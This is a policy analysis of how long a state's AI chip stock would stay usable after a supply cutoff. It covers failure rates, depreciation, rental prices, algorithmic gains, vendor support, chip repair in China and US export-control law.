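Shilov's article also spread the claim that data center chips survive for only one to three years. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated it at the end of October without adding evidence. Goedecke traced the claim to a screenshot posted on Twitter by an anonymous investor, Tech Fund. The screenshot quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who thought that under constant heavy use "the lifespan will be three years at most".

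Goedecke thinks the screenshot came from Tegus, a firm that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews. He argues that such interviews reward people for sounding certain, and that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have given it. Shilov acknowledged he could not verify who the architect was.

Public statements from Google and Amazon suggest longer chip lifetimes. According to Goedecke, Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs in production at full utilisation, and the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so Amazon's were roughly two to six years old.

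Neither statement gives a survival rate. A few eight-year-old TPUs could be the last of a much larger number, and a company can keep a server running by replacing its chips. Goedecke notes that Amazon might have had a stock of unused A100s to use as replacements.

The supercomputer records are better evidence against the claim that chips last one to three years. Delta ran 448 A100s for almost two and a half years, and its operators replaced four. If the claim were true, many more should have failed by then. Delta's chips had a lighter load than the architect described, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

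### Turning a rate into a surviving stock

If the same share of chips fails every year, the number still working after t years is

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − a)^t,

where S₀ is the number at the cutoff and a is the attrition rate. The losses compound, because each year's failures come out of a smaller stock. For example, Shilov multiplied 9 per cent by three to get a loss of 27 per cent after three years, but the formula gives 25 per cent.

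| Attrition rate | Left after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 4% a year | 96% | 92% | 88% | 82% | 66% | 17 years |
| 9% a year | 91% | 83% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 25% a year | 75% | 56% | 42% | 24% | 6% | 2.4 years |

An annual failure rate of 1 per cent is slightly above what the Delta operators experienced. For a fleet under heavy commercial use with normal repairs, 4 per cent is reasonable and falls in the middle of the range for Titan's lowest tier. For the same kind of fleet, 9 per cent is a cautious upper estimate, because it counts all 220 of Meta's faults as dead chips.

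A rate of 25 per cent is plausible only if a state cannot repair its machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, the clusters would have lost 22 to 46 per cent of their hardware in a year. Those failures may include parts other than AI chips, and a state could do some of the repairs itself. How many it could do depends on its access to spare parts and technical help, which a cutoff may also stop.

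China had around 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If deliveries and domestic production had both stopped then, about 2.4 million would still work after five years at an annual failure rate of 4 per cent, 1.9 million at 9 per cent and 700,000 at 25 per cent.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that failures had removed about 7 per cent of the installed stock, or 27 per cent on pessimistic assumptions. These are total losses up to that date, so they must be converted to annual rates for use in the formula. If sales had been growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year, the average chip was only about a year old, and the estimates imply attrition of just under 7 per cent and nearly 29 per cent a year. Without new deliveries, attrition of 7 per cent a year would remove about 30 per cent of the stock in five years.

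### When the rate does not stay constant

The formula treats new and old chips as equally likely to fail, which is roughly true only in the flat part of the bathtub curve. A state whose stock has grown 2.5-fold a year has bought 60 per cent of its chips in the last twelve months. Some of these will still have early defects when the cutoff begins, and the state may no longer be able to return them to the seller. The same applies to chips stockpiled without testing. Losses may therefore be higher than the formula predicts in the first year and lower for some years afterwards.

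Wear will probably raise the failure rate again eventually, but no one knows when. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, so the oldest are only about four years old. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in error rates on Delta during regular service, and double-bit errors on Summit held steady. The evidence so far is therefore against Shilov's view that chips probably fail more often after a year in service. Results from older chips may not hold for newer ones, which use more power and have more memory that can fail. Estimates beyond about five years should use a range of failure rates.

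The attrition rate also falls as weak chips drop out. According to *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the reliability of AI clusters, recent studies have found that systematic failures, which have an underlying cause such as a defect, are orders of magnitude more frequent than random ones. Once operators remove the defective chips, the rest should be more reliable than the original average, so an attrition rate measured in a fleet's first year may overstate the losses in its third.

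Chips also do not always fail independently. If a design has a flaw, as Titan's circuit boards did, thousands of chips can fail within a short period. Titan's operators were able to have the boards reworked, but a state cut off from the manufacturer could lose a large part of its stock in a way that an average failure rate would not predict.

### Making a fleet last longer

A state that knows it cannot replace its chips can run them in ways that wear them less. The architect whom Shilov quotes recommended lower utilisation, and the Summit results suggest this would help, because heavier lifetime use went with more memory errors. Errors also tended to follow large swings in power, so operators could cap a chip's peak power or smooth out its workload, losing little computing. Training large models causes many such swings because thousands of chips pause and restart together. During Llama 3's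 training, this could change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts.

Using chips less also reduces the computing they provide now. If running a chip half as much only doubles its life, it does the same total work over twice as long. This slower use suits a state that wants to keep a reserve, but not one racing to finish a training run before other states respond.

Operators can also take parts from dead machines. The chips usually sit in servers of eight, and one that will not restart can put the whole server out of use. Delta's operators marked a server as failed until they had replaced the bad chip. Suppose a state has 100 servers with 800 chips and loses 4 per cent of the chips a year at random. After five years about 650 chips still work, but only about 20 servers still have all eight original chips. Technicians could fill 81 servers by moving working chips out of damaged ones.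 Without these repairs, the state could still run some servers with fewer than eight chips, but they would be harder to use for large jobs.

Dismantled servers also provide power supplies, network cards and other parts whose failure would otherwise leave working chips idle. In Meta's log, faults in such parts caused 21 of the 419 interruptions, and network switches and cables caused another 35. The memory on a failed AI chip is much harder to reuse because packaging joins it permanently to the logic die. Technicians can generally swap chips only between servers of the same design, so a state that has accumulated many different models, through smuggling and by buying several rounds of weakened export versions, will salvage less from its failed servers than one with a uniform fleet.

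## Estimating how fast older chips lose their usefulness

An AI chip can lose most of its market value while still computing as fast as when it was installed. Companies usually depreciate AI chips over five or six years, while critics say they last three or fewer. Both figures describe how long a chip is worth owning when better ones are on sale. A state under a cutoff cannot buy better ones, so neither figure measures how long its chips will stay useful.

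### Why a working chip loses value

Each year Nvidia and its competitors release chips that do more computing per watt. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) draws on a report by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates to explain that cloud companies are short of electricity, so they get the most computing from their supply by using the newest chips. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the H100 does about three times as many 8-bit operations per second, so the A100 uses about 1.8 times as much electricity per operation. A data center that has run out of power can therefore almost double its computing by replacing working A100s with H100s.

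In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes several values that people tend to confuse. The exit value is what a buyer would pay for the chip today. The replacement value is what the same amount of computing would cost new, and it falls quickly as chips improve. The value in use is what the chip earns for its current owner, which can stay high after the other two have dropped. Value in use is the relevant measure for a state that cannot buy chips.

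Accounting life is a separate measure, the number of years over which a company spreads a server's cost. The company usually divides the cost into equal annual parts, called depreciation. For a billion dollars of servers, depreciation is $167 million a year on a six-year schedule and $200 million on a five-year one. Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that both American and international rules define useful life as the period over which the company itself expects to use the asset. Accounting life therefore depends on when a company plans to replace its chips, and two companies can reasonably choose different lives for identical ones.

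### The schedules companies use

Until 2020, large cloud companies commonly wrote off servers over three or four years. Amazon moved from three years to four in January 2020 because its servers were staying useful for longer, and its rivals followed. By 2023 or 2024, the three biggest clouds had all moved to six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). They made these changes before most of their spending on AI, so the schedules reflect experience with ordinary servers.

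The schedules in the table come from the companies' latest annual reports as of October 2026. Sean, a writer for the investor site Second Order, collected them in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026). The reports don't list AI chips separately, so the figures cover servers in general.

| Company | Years over which it spreads the cost of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six, and five for some servers and network equipment | Cut from six to five for that subset in January 2025 |
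| Meta | Five to 5.5 | Raised to 5.5 for most servers in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six | None stated in the report for 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six | None stated in the report for fiscal 2026 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips | Six | Raised from five in January 2023 |

Oracle has also lengthened its depreciation schedule in recent years, and Cooper puts typical server lives for these companies at five or six years. Smaller AI clouds are more cautious, with SiliconANGLE reporting five years for Lambda Labs and four for Nebius.

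On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the shorter life to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. Amazon's change raised its depreciation that year by $1.4 billion, and Meta's lowered its depreciation by $2.92 billion. There was no general move to shorter lives in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated an estimate of five to six years in his letter to shareholders that spring. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, lists seven companies that recently changed the estimated lives of their servers or similar equipment, and only Amazon shortened them.

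### The dispute over $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by stretching their depreciation schedules. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), he got this figure by replacing the companies' assumed useful lives of four to six years with the two to three years he considers realistic.

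Another critic, Mihir Kshirsagar, argues for a similar lifetime of one to three years in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He relies partly on the unnamed Google architect's claim about physical failure, which fits badly with the supercomputer records. His stronger argument is that Nvidia's GB200 system answers requests four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company that still relies on three-year-old chips may be unable to match its competitors' prices.

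Brightman calculates that an H100 made $36,000 of profit in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, and he concludes that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. But he counts the purchase price and the cost of capital as expenses. Depreciating a $30,000 chip over six years adds $5,000 a year to expenses, so a chip that loses $4,400 could still earn slightly more than it costs to run, which would give its owner good reason to keep using it.

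Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers assign chips useful lives of four to six years based on how long they actually use them. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years ago still ran at full utilisation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Both companies have a financial interest in long chip lives. Cooper, who has no such obvious stake, also doubts the accusation of misreporting, because a company that sets its chips' useful lives too long must eventually report a loss. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

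Even if Burry is right about the profits, the estimate of how long installed chips delay a cutoff's effect need not change. Cloud companies would then replace their chips sooner than their accounts assume, but they can do that only while they can buy new ones.

### What old chips rent and sell for

Rental prices show what users will pay for an hour on an old chip. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, a commentary for investors, Chris Zeoli (2026) gathers H100 prices from several sources. The chip rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and about $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38 per cent in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, even as newer chips arrived.

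The reason was a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published that April, compared renting a cluster of chips to trying to buy drugs. By mid-October, actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Transaction prices are the better guide because providers can advertise any price. H100 prices were still rising in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

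The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli puts the price six years later at $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 per cent a year. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour, most of it for data center space and only $0.05 for electricity. Even at $1.02 an hour, the rental price is about two and a half times the running cost.

Demand for the A100 also rose during 2026. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn, a company that sells price data, found that the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 per cent between March and September, while the short-term price rose 20 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave signed an A100 contract running into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. CoreWeave also said that when a contract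 for a batch of H100s expired, it immediately rented them out again at 95 per cent of the original price.

Resale evidence is thinner and less favourable. The National Law Review, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in December 2025 that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year schedule leaves half the cost on the books at that point, so the accounts somewhat overstated the systems' value. The report also came only two months after contract rents hit their lowest point. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips change hands and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts.

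Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 would have earned its owner $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third. He assumes it was in use 70 per cent of the time in both years, so it did the same amount of computing for less than half the money. Rents fell because more and better chips became available elsewhere. A cutoff removes that competition inside the state, so rents there would probably rise.

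### How long a design trains the largest models

Epoch AI measures obsolescence without using prices. For each chip design, it calculates the time from the design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training computation. It treats a design as obsolete once seven months have passed without such a model, because 95 per cent of past gaps between such models were shorter.

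Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5, for Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and the four later designs that have finished. The seven earlier designs had a median of 2.6 years, but Epoch AI considers them less relevant because training was not yet an industrial business. The sample of five designs is small, and the measure slightly overstates the time because companies publish a model weeks or months after training it.

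The period of frontier use starts when a design goes on sale, so a state that buys chips two years after their release would have a median of about two years left. The H100, on sale since 2022, would reach the end of the median period during 2026. Much of China's stock consists of older designs or weakened export versions, which have even less time left by this measure or never qualified as frontier chips.

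Yet a chip design stops being used for top-ten models because the largest models keep growing. The A100 has probably trained its last top-ten model, but a thousand A100s can still complete any training run they could complete in 2020. Cloud companies also move older chips to other work. SiliconANGLE describes a typical progression of two years training large models, two years answering users' requests and two years on work that can wait, such as analysing data overnight.

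Epoch AI's 3.9-year figure estimates how long chips stay competitive with everyone else's, assuming everyone else keeps buying new chips. It is useful for judging a state's relative capacity but not much help for judging its absolute capacity.

### What changes when a state cannot buy newer chips

Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an Nvidia design from 2016, in September 2026, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 a year earlier, when the design was eight years old. Zeoli notes that both companies retired the chips because they had better uses for the space and power, not because the chips had stopped working. A state under a cutoff has no newer imported chips to put in that space, so the main reason for retiring an old chip disappears. A state with its own chip industry might still replace some imported chips with domestic ones, but only if it runs out of power before it runs out of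 chips.

Older chips use more electricity per calculation. By Zeoli's figures this expense is small, since an A100 at the lowest current rent would still earn about its running costs if electricity cost ten times as much. The limit on a state's power supply matters more. A state that planned to add computing by upgrading existing buildings would have to build new power plants and connections instead, and it would have no new chips to use the power. Most states under a cutoff would therefore be limited by their number of chips, with power fairly plentiful.

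China is the closest real case of a chip supply cutoff. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, quotes analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, who call Chinese demand for AI chips "insatiable" because the country's supply is several times smaller than America's and several generations behind in quality. They expect chips that would find fewer buyers elsewhere to keep selling on the black market there.

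Even a state that scrapped its chips on a fixed schedule could keep most of them for several years. Suppose its stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, so most of its chips are new when the cutoff comes. If it retired each chip six years after buying it, 94 per cent of the stock would still be running after three years and 60 per cent after five. With a three-year life, the longest that Burry or Kshirsagar considers realistic, 60 per cent would remain after two years and none after three. With a one-year life, Kshirsagar's lowest figure, none would remain after one year. But the stock would disappear that fast only if the state threw away working chips that it could not replace.

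Old chips would also fall behind more slowly if an international agreement slowed chip production everywhere. Suppose two states have equal stocks and one loses its deliveries. If the other's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the first state has 6 per cent as much computing power as the other after three years. If the agreement holds the other's growth to 20 per cent a year, the first state still has 58 per cent as much. An agreement that restrains everyone therefore weakens the cutoff meant to enforce it, at least if the violator cares about keeping up with rivals.

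Slower progress also makes stockpiling more attractive. In the earlier example, a boxed chip lost 30 per cent of its value in a year, and buying early was worthwhile once the chance of a cutoff passed 25 per cent. If the chip lost only 10 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 8 per cent.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

While hardware ages, the methods for training AI models improve. Developers find better ways to prepare data, design networks and adjust weights, so a model of a given ability takes fewer FLOP to train each year, and a fixed stock of chips can train a more capable one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses an estimate of about threefold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold.

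Suppose a cutoff leaves a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents, that these fail at 4 per cent a year, and that the state can use all of them in a single 90-day training run. If each performs 10^15 FLOP per second, as Scher and colleagues assume, the first run uses 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times as much as the run for DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying a later run's FLOP by the improvement in methods since the cutoff gives the FLOP that an equally capable model would have needed on the day of the cutoff.

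| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | FLOP in a 90-day run | Worth at the cutoff's methods, if efficiency triples each year | The same, if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9,200 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 8,800 | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

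After three years the state has lost 12 per cent of its chips, but its best run is worth 24 times as much as its first at the lower estimate and about 190 times as much at the higher. Failures would have to destroy two-thirds of the stock every year to cancel out even the lower estimate of a threefold improvement per year, and no attrition rate in the hardware records is close to that.

If methods keep improving at these rates, a state that cannot train a particular model on the first day of a cutoff will gradually gain the ability. People tend to imagine the opposite, a state that can train dangerous models at first and gradually loses the ability. A model that needs 100 times as much computing as the state can supply would come within its reach in a little over four years at the threefold rate and in under three at the sixfold rate.

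These rates may be too high for a state in that position. It benefits only from methods it knows about, and foreign developers may keep their best ones secret. It can look for its own, but testing them takes experiments that use the same scarce chips as the training run. Both estimates also come from years when the industry's computing power grew very fast, and progress may slow if an agreement limits computing or restricts research on training methods. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, the state's best run after three years would still be worth about three times its first.

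Rivals also use better algorithms, and they run them on more chips. Algorithmic progress therefore doesn't improve a state's relative capacity unless its own researchers are ahead. It matters most when an agreement aims to keep anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability. Because algorithms improve, a compute ceiling such as 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

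Improved software can also make old chips faster, separately from any gains from better training methods. Alpine Macro's analysts say updates have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Much of that software comes from Nvidia, so a state might stop receiving it when chip deliveries stop. Some newer methods also need features that old chips lack. The A100, for example, lacks the H100's circuits for training with 8-bit floating-point numbers. A state with many A100s would therefore get less out of the newest methods than the table suggests.

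## Checking what the chips still need from the vendor

An attrition rate of 4 per cent a year depends on someone repairing the machines. In many data centers, the vendor does some of the repairs. It also supplies the software that runs the chips. The vendor could withdraw this support on the day it stops deliveries. How far that would shorten the delay depends on how much of the support a data center needs continuously and how much software and how many spare parts it already has on site.

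### What stops and what keeps running

Five kinds of software sit between an Nvidia chip and the person using it. Firmware, stored on the chip and on the server's control boards, starts the hardware and manages its power and memory. The driver runs on the server and passes work to the chip. Most AI software written for Nvidia chips relies on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools and libraries. Many companies also pay for enterprise software, which bundles tested AI programs with technical help, and use management tools that monitor thousands of chips and assign jobs to them. The rest of vendor support consists of spare parts, warranty replacement of failed chips, and engineers who come to the data center.

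The times in the last column are rough estimates for an owner with competent technicians and no new deliveries.

| Layer | What stops on the day support ends | What keeps working | When the owner feels the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Fixes and new versions | The version already on each chip | When a serious bug appears, perhaps after years |
| Drivers | Regular bug and security fixes | The installed driver | After a year or more, sooner if attackers can reach the machines |
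| CUDA and other libraries | New versions | Installed versions and the programs written for them | After two years or more, as outside software begins to require newer versions |
| Paid enterprise software | Updates, help and licence renewals | Open-source parts, and the rest until the licence ends | When the licence ends |
| Cluster management tools | Services that the vendor hosts | Tools on the owner's own servers | At once, but the loss is small |
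| Spare parts | Deliveries | Parts on the shelf | After some months, when the shelf is empty |
| Warranty replacement | New chips in exchange for failed ones | Chips that have not failed | From the first failure, with losses adding up over a year |
| Engineers on site | Visits and remote diagnosis | Clusters already in service | Within weeks at half-built clusters, later elsewhere |

A data center that loses access to the vendor's software can mostly keep running as it is, but without parts and repairs it loses capacity as machines fail. Firmware is a partial exception because lacking the right version can hinder repairs. Hoffman and Smith identify differences between machines, including hidden differences in their low-level state, as a main difficulty in running more than 10,000 GPUs. Technicians who rebuild servers from salvaged parts will create more of these differences, and without the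 vendor they may lack the firmware version that would make the parts match.

### How long Nvidia supports old chips

Nvidia maintains its data center drivers in separate branches, each with an end date. According to Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle*, an ordinary production branch receives bug and security fixes every quarter for one year. A long-term branch receives them for three years, and Nvidia issues at least one for every hardware generation. Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives June 2028 as the end date for the current long-term branch, R580, and March 2027 for the newer production branch, R595. A state that lost support in December 2026 while running R580 would therefore miss about 18 months of fixes for that driver. After June 2028, ordinary customers would also stop receiving R580 fixes, but they could move to a newer branch.

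Newer driver branches stop supporting old chips after about a decade. TechPowerUp counted nine years of driver updates for Kepler, which Nvidia launched in 2012. Khan reports in *NVIDIA Is Cutting Off Driver Support For GTX 700, 900, and 1000* that R580 will be the last driver series for three later generations. One of them includes the V100, as *Nvidia Volta and Older GPUs Will Be Deprecated Post 580 Driver Releases* (2025) notes, and CUDA 12 is the last version of Nvidia's libraries that will run on it. R580 ends in June 2028, so the V100, released in 2017, will have received fixes for 11 years. If Nvidia treats the H100 the same way, its support will last until about 2033.

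Support also continues long after sales end. Nvidia shipped its last P100s, a design from 2016, in April 2019. It fully supported its virtual GPU software on them for three more years and scheduled maintenance to end in July 2026. If a supplier withdrew support for a fleet of H100s today, the owner would lose six or seven years of updates it could otherwise expect.

Those updates also speed up chips that already work well. Alpine Macro estimates that software made the A100 two to three times as fast in its first five years, which works out at 15 to 25 per cent a year. A state without support would keep past improvements but miss future ones, unless its own programmers could replace them. Most of the gain probably comes in a design's first years, so a fleet of old chips would lose less than a fleet of new ones.

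The loss of CUDA updates would have a gradual effect. A training program that runs on CUDA 12 today will still run on it in five years, but developers elsewhere will write new programs for later versions, and someone will have to adapt those to the old one. This is a steady expense for a state with many programmers, but a smaller state might lose the ability to use the newest open-source AI software at all.

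### Remote shutdown and location checks

Support matters much more if a chip needs regular permission from its maker to keep running. Nvidia's data center chips apparently do not. In August 2025 Nvidia declared in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs have no means of remote shutdown and should not have any. It argued that hackers could exploit any such control, citing the 1993 Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Security researchers found flaws in that chip that allowed tampering. Nvidia distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that customers install and can see.

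Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over fears that the H20 could be tracked, and that American legislators were considering a requirement for location checks. But there is also independent evidence. Chinese data centers have been running smuggled H100s for years, and Nvidia has no customer relationship with their owners. If the chips had needed to contact Nvidia to keep working, they would have stopped.

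In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for customers with large fleets of its chips. An open-source program on each server sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Customers choose whether to install the program, which can read a chip's settings but not change them. The software can also report which country a chip is operating in, according to a company statement to Wccftech. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that this feature comes first to the Blackwell generation, which is newer than most chips now in service.

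If Nvidia closed the portal to a state, the state's operators would lose a convenient overview of their machines but would still have Nvidia's older diagnostic tool, Data Center GPU Manager, which runs locally, as TechSpot explains. Nvidia also could not use the portal's software to locate the chips of a state that had broken an agreement, because the operators could remove it. Scher and Thiergart consider stronger location checks, in which the chip itself proves where it is. These would need newly made chips or a second processor beside each existing one, with better protection against tampering than current chips have. Chips already in a violator's data centers when a cutoff begins would not have these checks.

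Licensed software is the main exception. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one chip, gets its licences from a licence server, and Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Lifecycle Policy* ties how long the company supports the software to the age of the hardware. Nvidia's paid AI Enterprise package also comes in releases with fixed support periods, according to *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Lifecycle Policy*. A cloud company that rents out fractions of chips could have problems when such licences lapse, but a developer that trains large models uses whole chips and doesn't need the virtual GPU software.

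### Repairs without Nvidia

Chinese owners of banned Nvidia chips already do without the company's parts and repairs. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, carried by BNN Bloomberg, July 2025) describes about a dozen small companies that repair these chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One had repaired gaming chips for 15 years and started repairing AI chips in late 2024. By the following summer, its owners had set up a separate company that handled up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another firm, which had switched from renting out chips to repairing them, could repair up to 200 a month.

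The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each chip, depending on the fault, and the smaller one charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. Repair was much cheaper than buying smuggled chips. A smuggled server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips cost more than 3 million yuan, or over 375,000 yuan a chip. Repairs included testing software, fixing fans, finding and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective chip during its warranty, which normally lasts three years.

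If all twelve firms repaired between 200 and 500 chips a month, they could handle 29,000 to 72,000 a year. This is probably too high, since the two firms that spoke to Reuters gave their maximum output and may be among the biggest. Industry sources said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so 20 to 50 per cent of a fleet would need repair each year. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. If each is counted as one chip, they would need 130,000 to 330,000 repairs a year, which is more than the twelve firms could handle on these estimates.

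If the most favourable of these figures are right, 20 per cent of the chips would fail each year and the repair trade would save a little over half of them, leaving attrition of about 9 per cent. The least favourable figures imply that China loses nearly half its smuggled chips every year, which is hard to reconcile with the supercomputer records. The repairers' two-to-five-year figure probably includes minor faults that an operator can fix alone, and it comes from people who mainly see broken chips. Large Chinese companies presumably also have their own technicians. An attrition rate of 9 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for a state with a repair industry like China's, while 25 per cent is more suitable for a state without one.

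The repair trade also grew quickly. One firm with relevant experience went from repairing no AI chips to repairing 500 a month in less than a year, including the time it took to find parts, equipment and trained staff. Other firms could do the same if a cutoff increased demand. Parts are the tighter limit, because repairers can take boards and connectors from dead machines but cannot make a new logic die. Most countries also have nothing like the electronics industry around Shenzhen, so China's experience is a poor guide to how a smaller importer would cope.

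Customers were paying for repairs, and for smuggled Nvidia chips without a warranty, at a time when Huawei was offering its own chips with full support. The prices they paid suggest that the chips were worth using without Nvidia's support, although Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support "is a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

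### What American law allows a supplier to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, treats lawfully delivered chips very differently from smuggled ones. An exporter normally needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China unless a licence exception applies. BIS has closed most of these exceptions for advanced chips, but eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as it stood in July 2026, leaves open two that matter for maintenance. One covers servicing and replacement parts, and the other covers unrestricted technology and software (Code of Federal Regulations, *License Exceptions*, 2019).

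The servicing exception allows a supplier to replace broken parts one for one in equipment it exported lawfully, but not to send spares for the customer to store. The software exception covers the minimum software and instructions needed to run lawfully exported equipment, as well as bug fixes that add no new functions. BIS leaves only these two parts of the software exception available for advanced chips. On this reading, Nvidia could still replace a dead A800 that it sold to a Chinese company before the October 2023 ban. Reuters reported that Nvidia cannot legally provide repairs or replacements for restricted products in China. That is clearly correct for smuggled chips, but it may overstate the limits on servicing older, lawful deliveries.

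BIS could end even this support immediately, because it can revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice and order shipments already in transit to turn back. The United States could therefore extend a supply cutoff to parts and updates without a new law, though other countries whose companies supply parts would also have to act.

US law already forbids support for smuggled chips. BIS's *General Prohibitions* bars anyone from selling, financing, transporting, using or servicing an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. No licence exception lifts this ban. A Chinese repair shop has little to fear from the ban, but it rules out support from Nvidia, its authorised partners and any other company that cares about its access to the American market.

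The same ban can apply to chips that arrived lawfully. BIS attaches many conditions to its licences for China, and breaking one is also a violation. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A supplier who knows that a recipient has broken these conditions can no longer lawfully service that recipient's chips. An international agreement could work the same way by attaching to every delivery a licence that requires the buyer to respect the compute limit. A breach would then end lawful service for all the chips delivered on those terms.

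BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, extends this control to data centers outside China. It requires a licence for exports to any data center that the exporter knows will supply Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. The requirement covers the chips and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, "associated software and technology, wherever located". A company that sent controlled software or repair instructions to such a data center in Malaysia could need a licence, even if all the chips were already there. The rule also applies if a data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, whoever originally bought the chips.

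The servicing exceptions may not apply here. They override the general prohibitions on exports to particular countries, but BIS wrote the new rule as a control on how a customer uses the chips, and licence exceptions do not normally override such controls. Unless BIS has separately allowed maintenance, a data center in Malaysia with Chinese customers could have more trouble getting lawful service than one in Beijing that bought its chips before the ban.

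It is less certain that the rule covers ordinary drivers. Some of the software categories on the American control list concern programs for designing or making chips, whereas a driver only runs a chip. BIS has long treated a foreign user's download from an American company as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. But Nvidia publishes its data center drivers on an open web page that still lists the A800 and H800, which it designed for China, as supported chips. To withhold drivers from one state, Nvidia would have to stop publishing them openly for everyone.

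Paid software is easier to withhold than free software because the seller knows the customer and must issue a licence key. In December 2024 BIS clarified its controls on some software keys that unlock items such as software tools. Export controls on software therefore work best on paid software, but that is the software a determined state needs least.

### Losing support compared with losing supply

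Suppose a state has 100 chips and expected its stock to grow 2.5-fold a year. If deliveries stop but vendor support continues, it loses 4 per cent of its chips in a year and has 96 instead of 250. If vendor support stops too, it loses 9 per cent where local firms do the repairs, leaving 91, and 25 per cent where almost nobody can do them, leaving 75.

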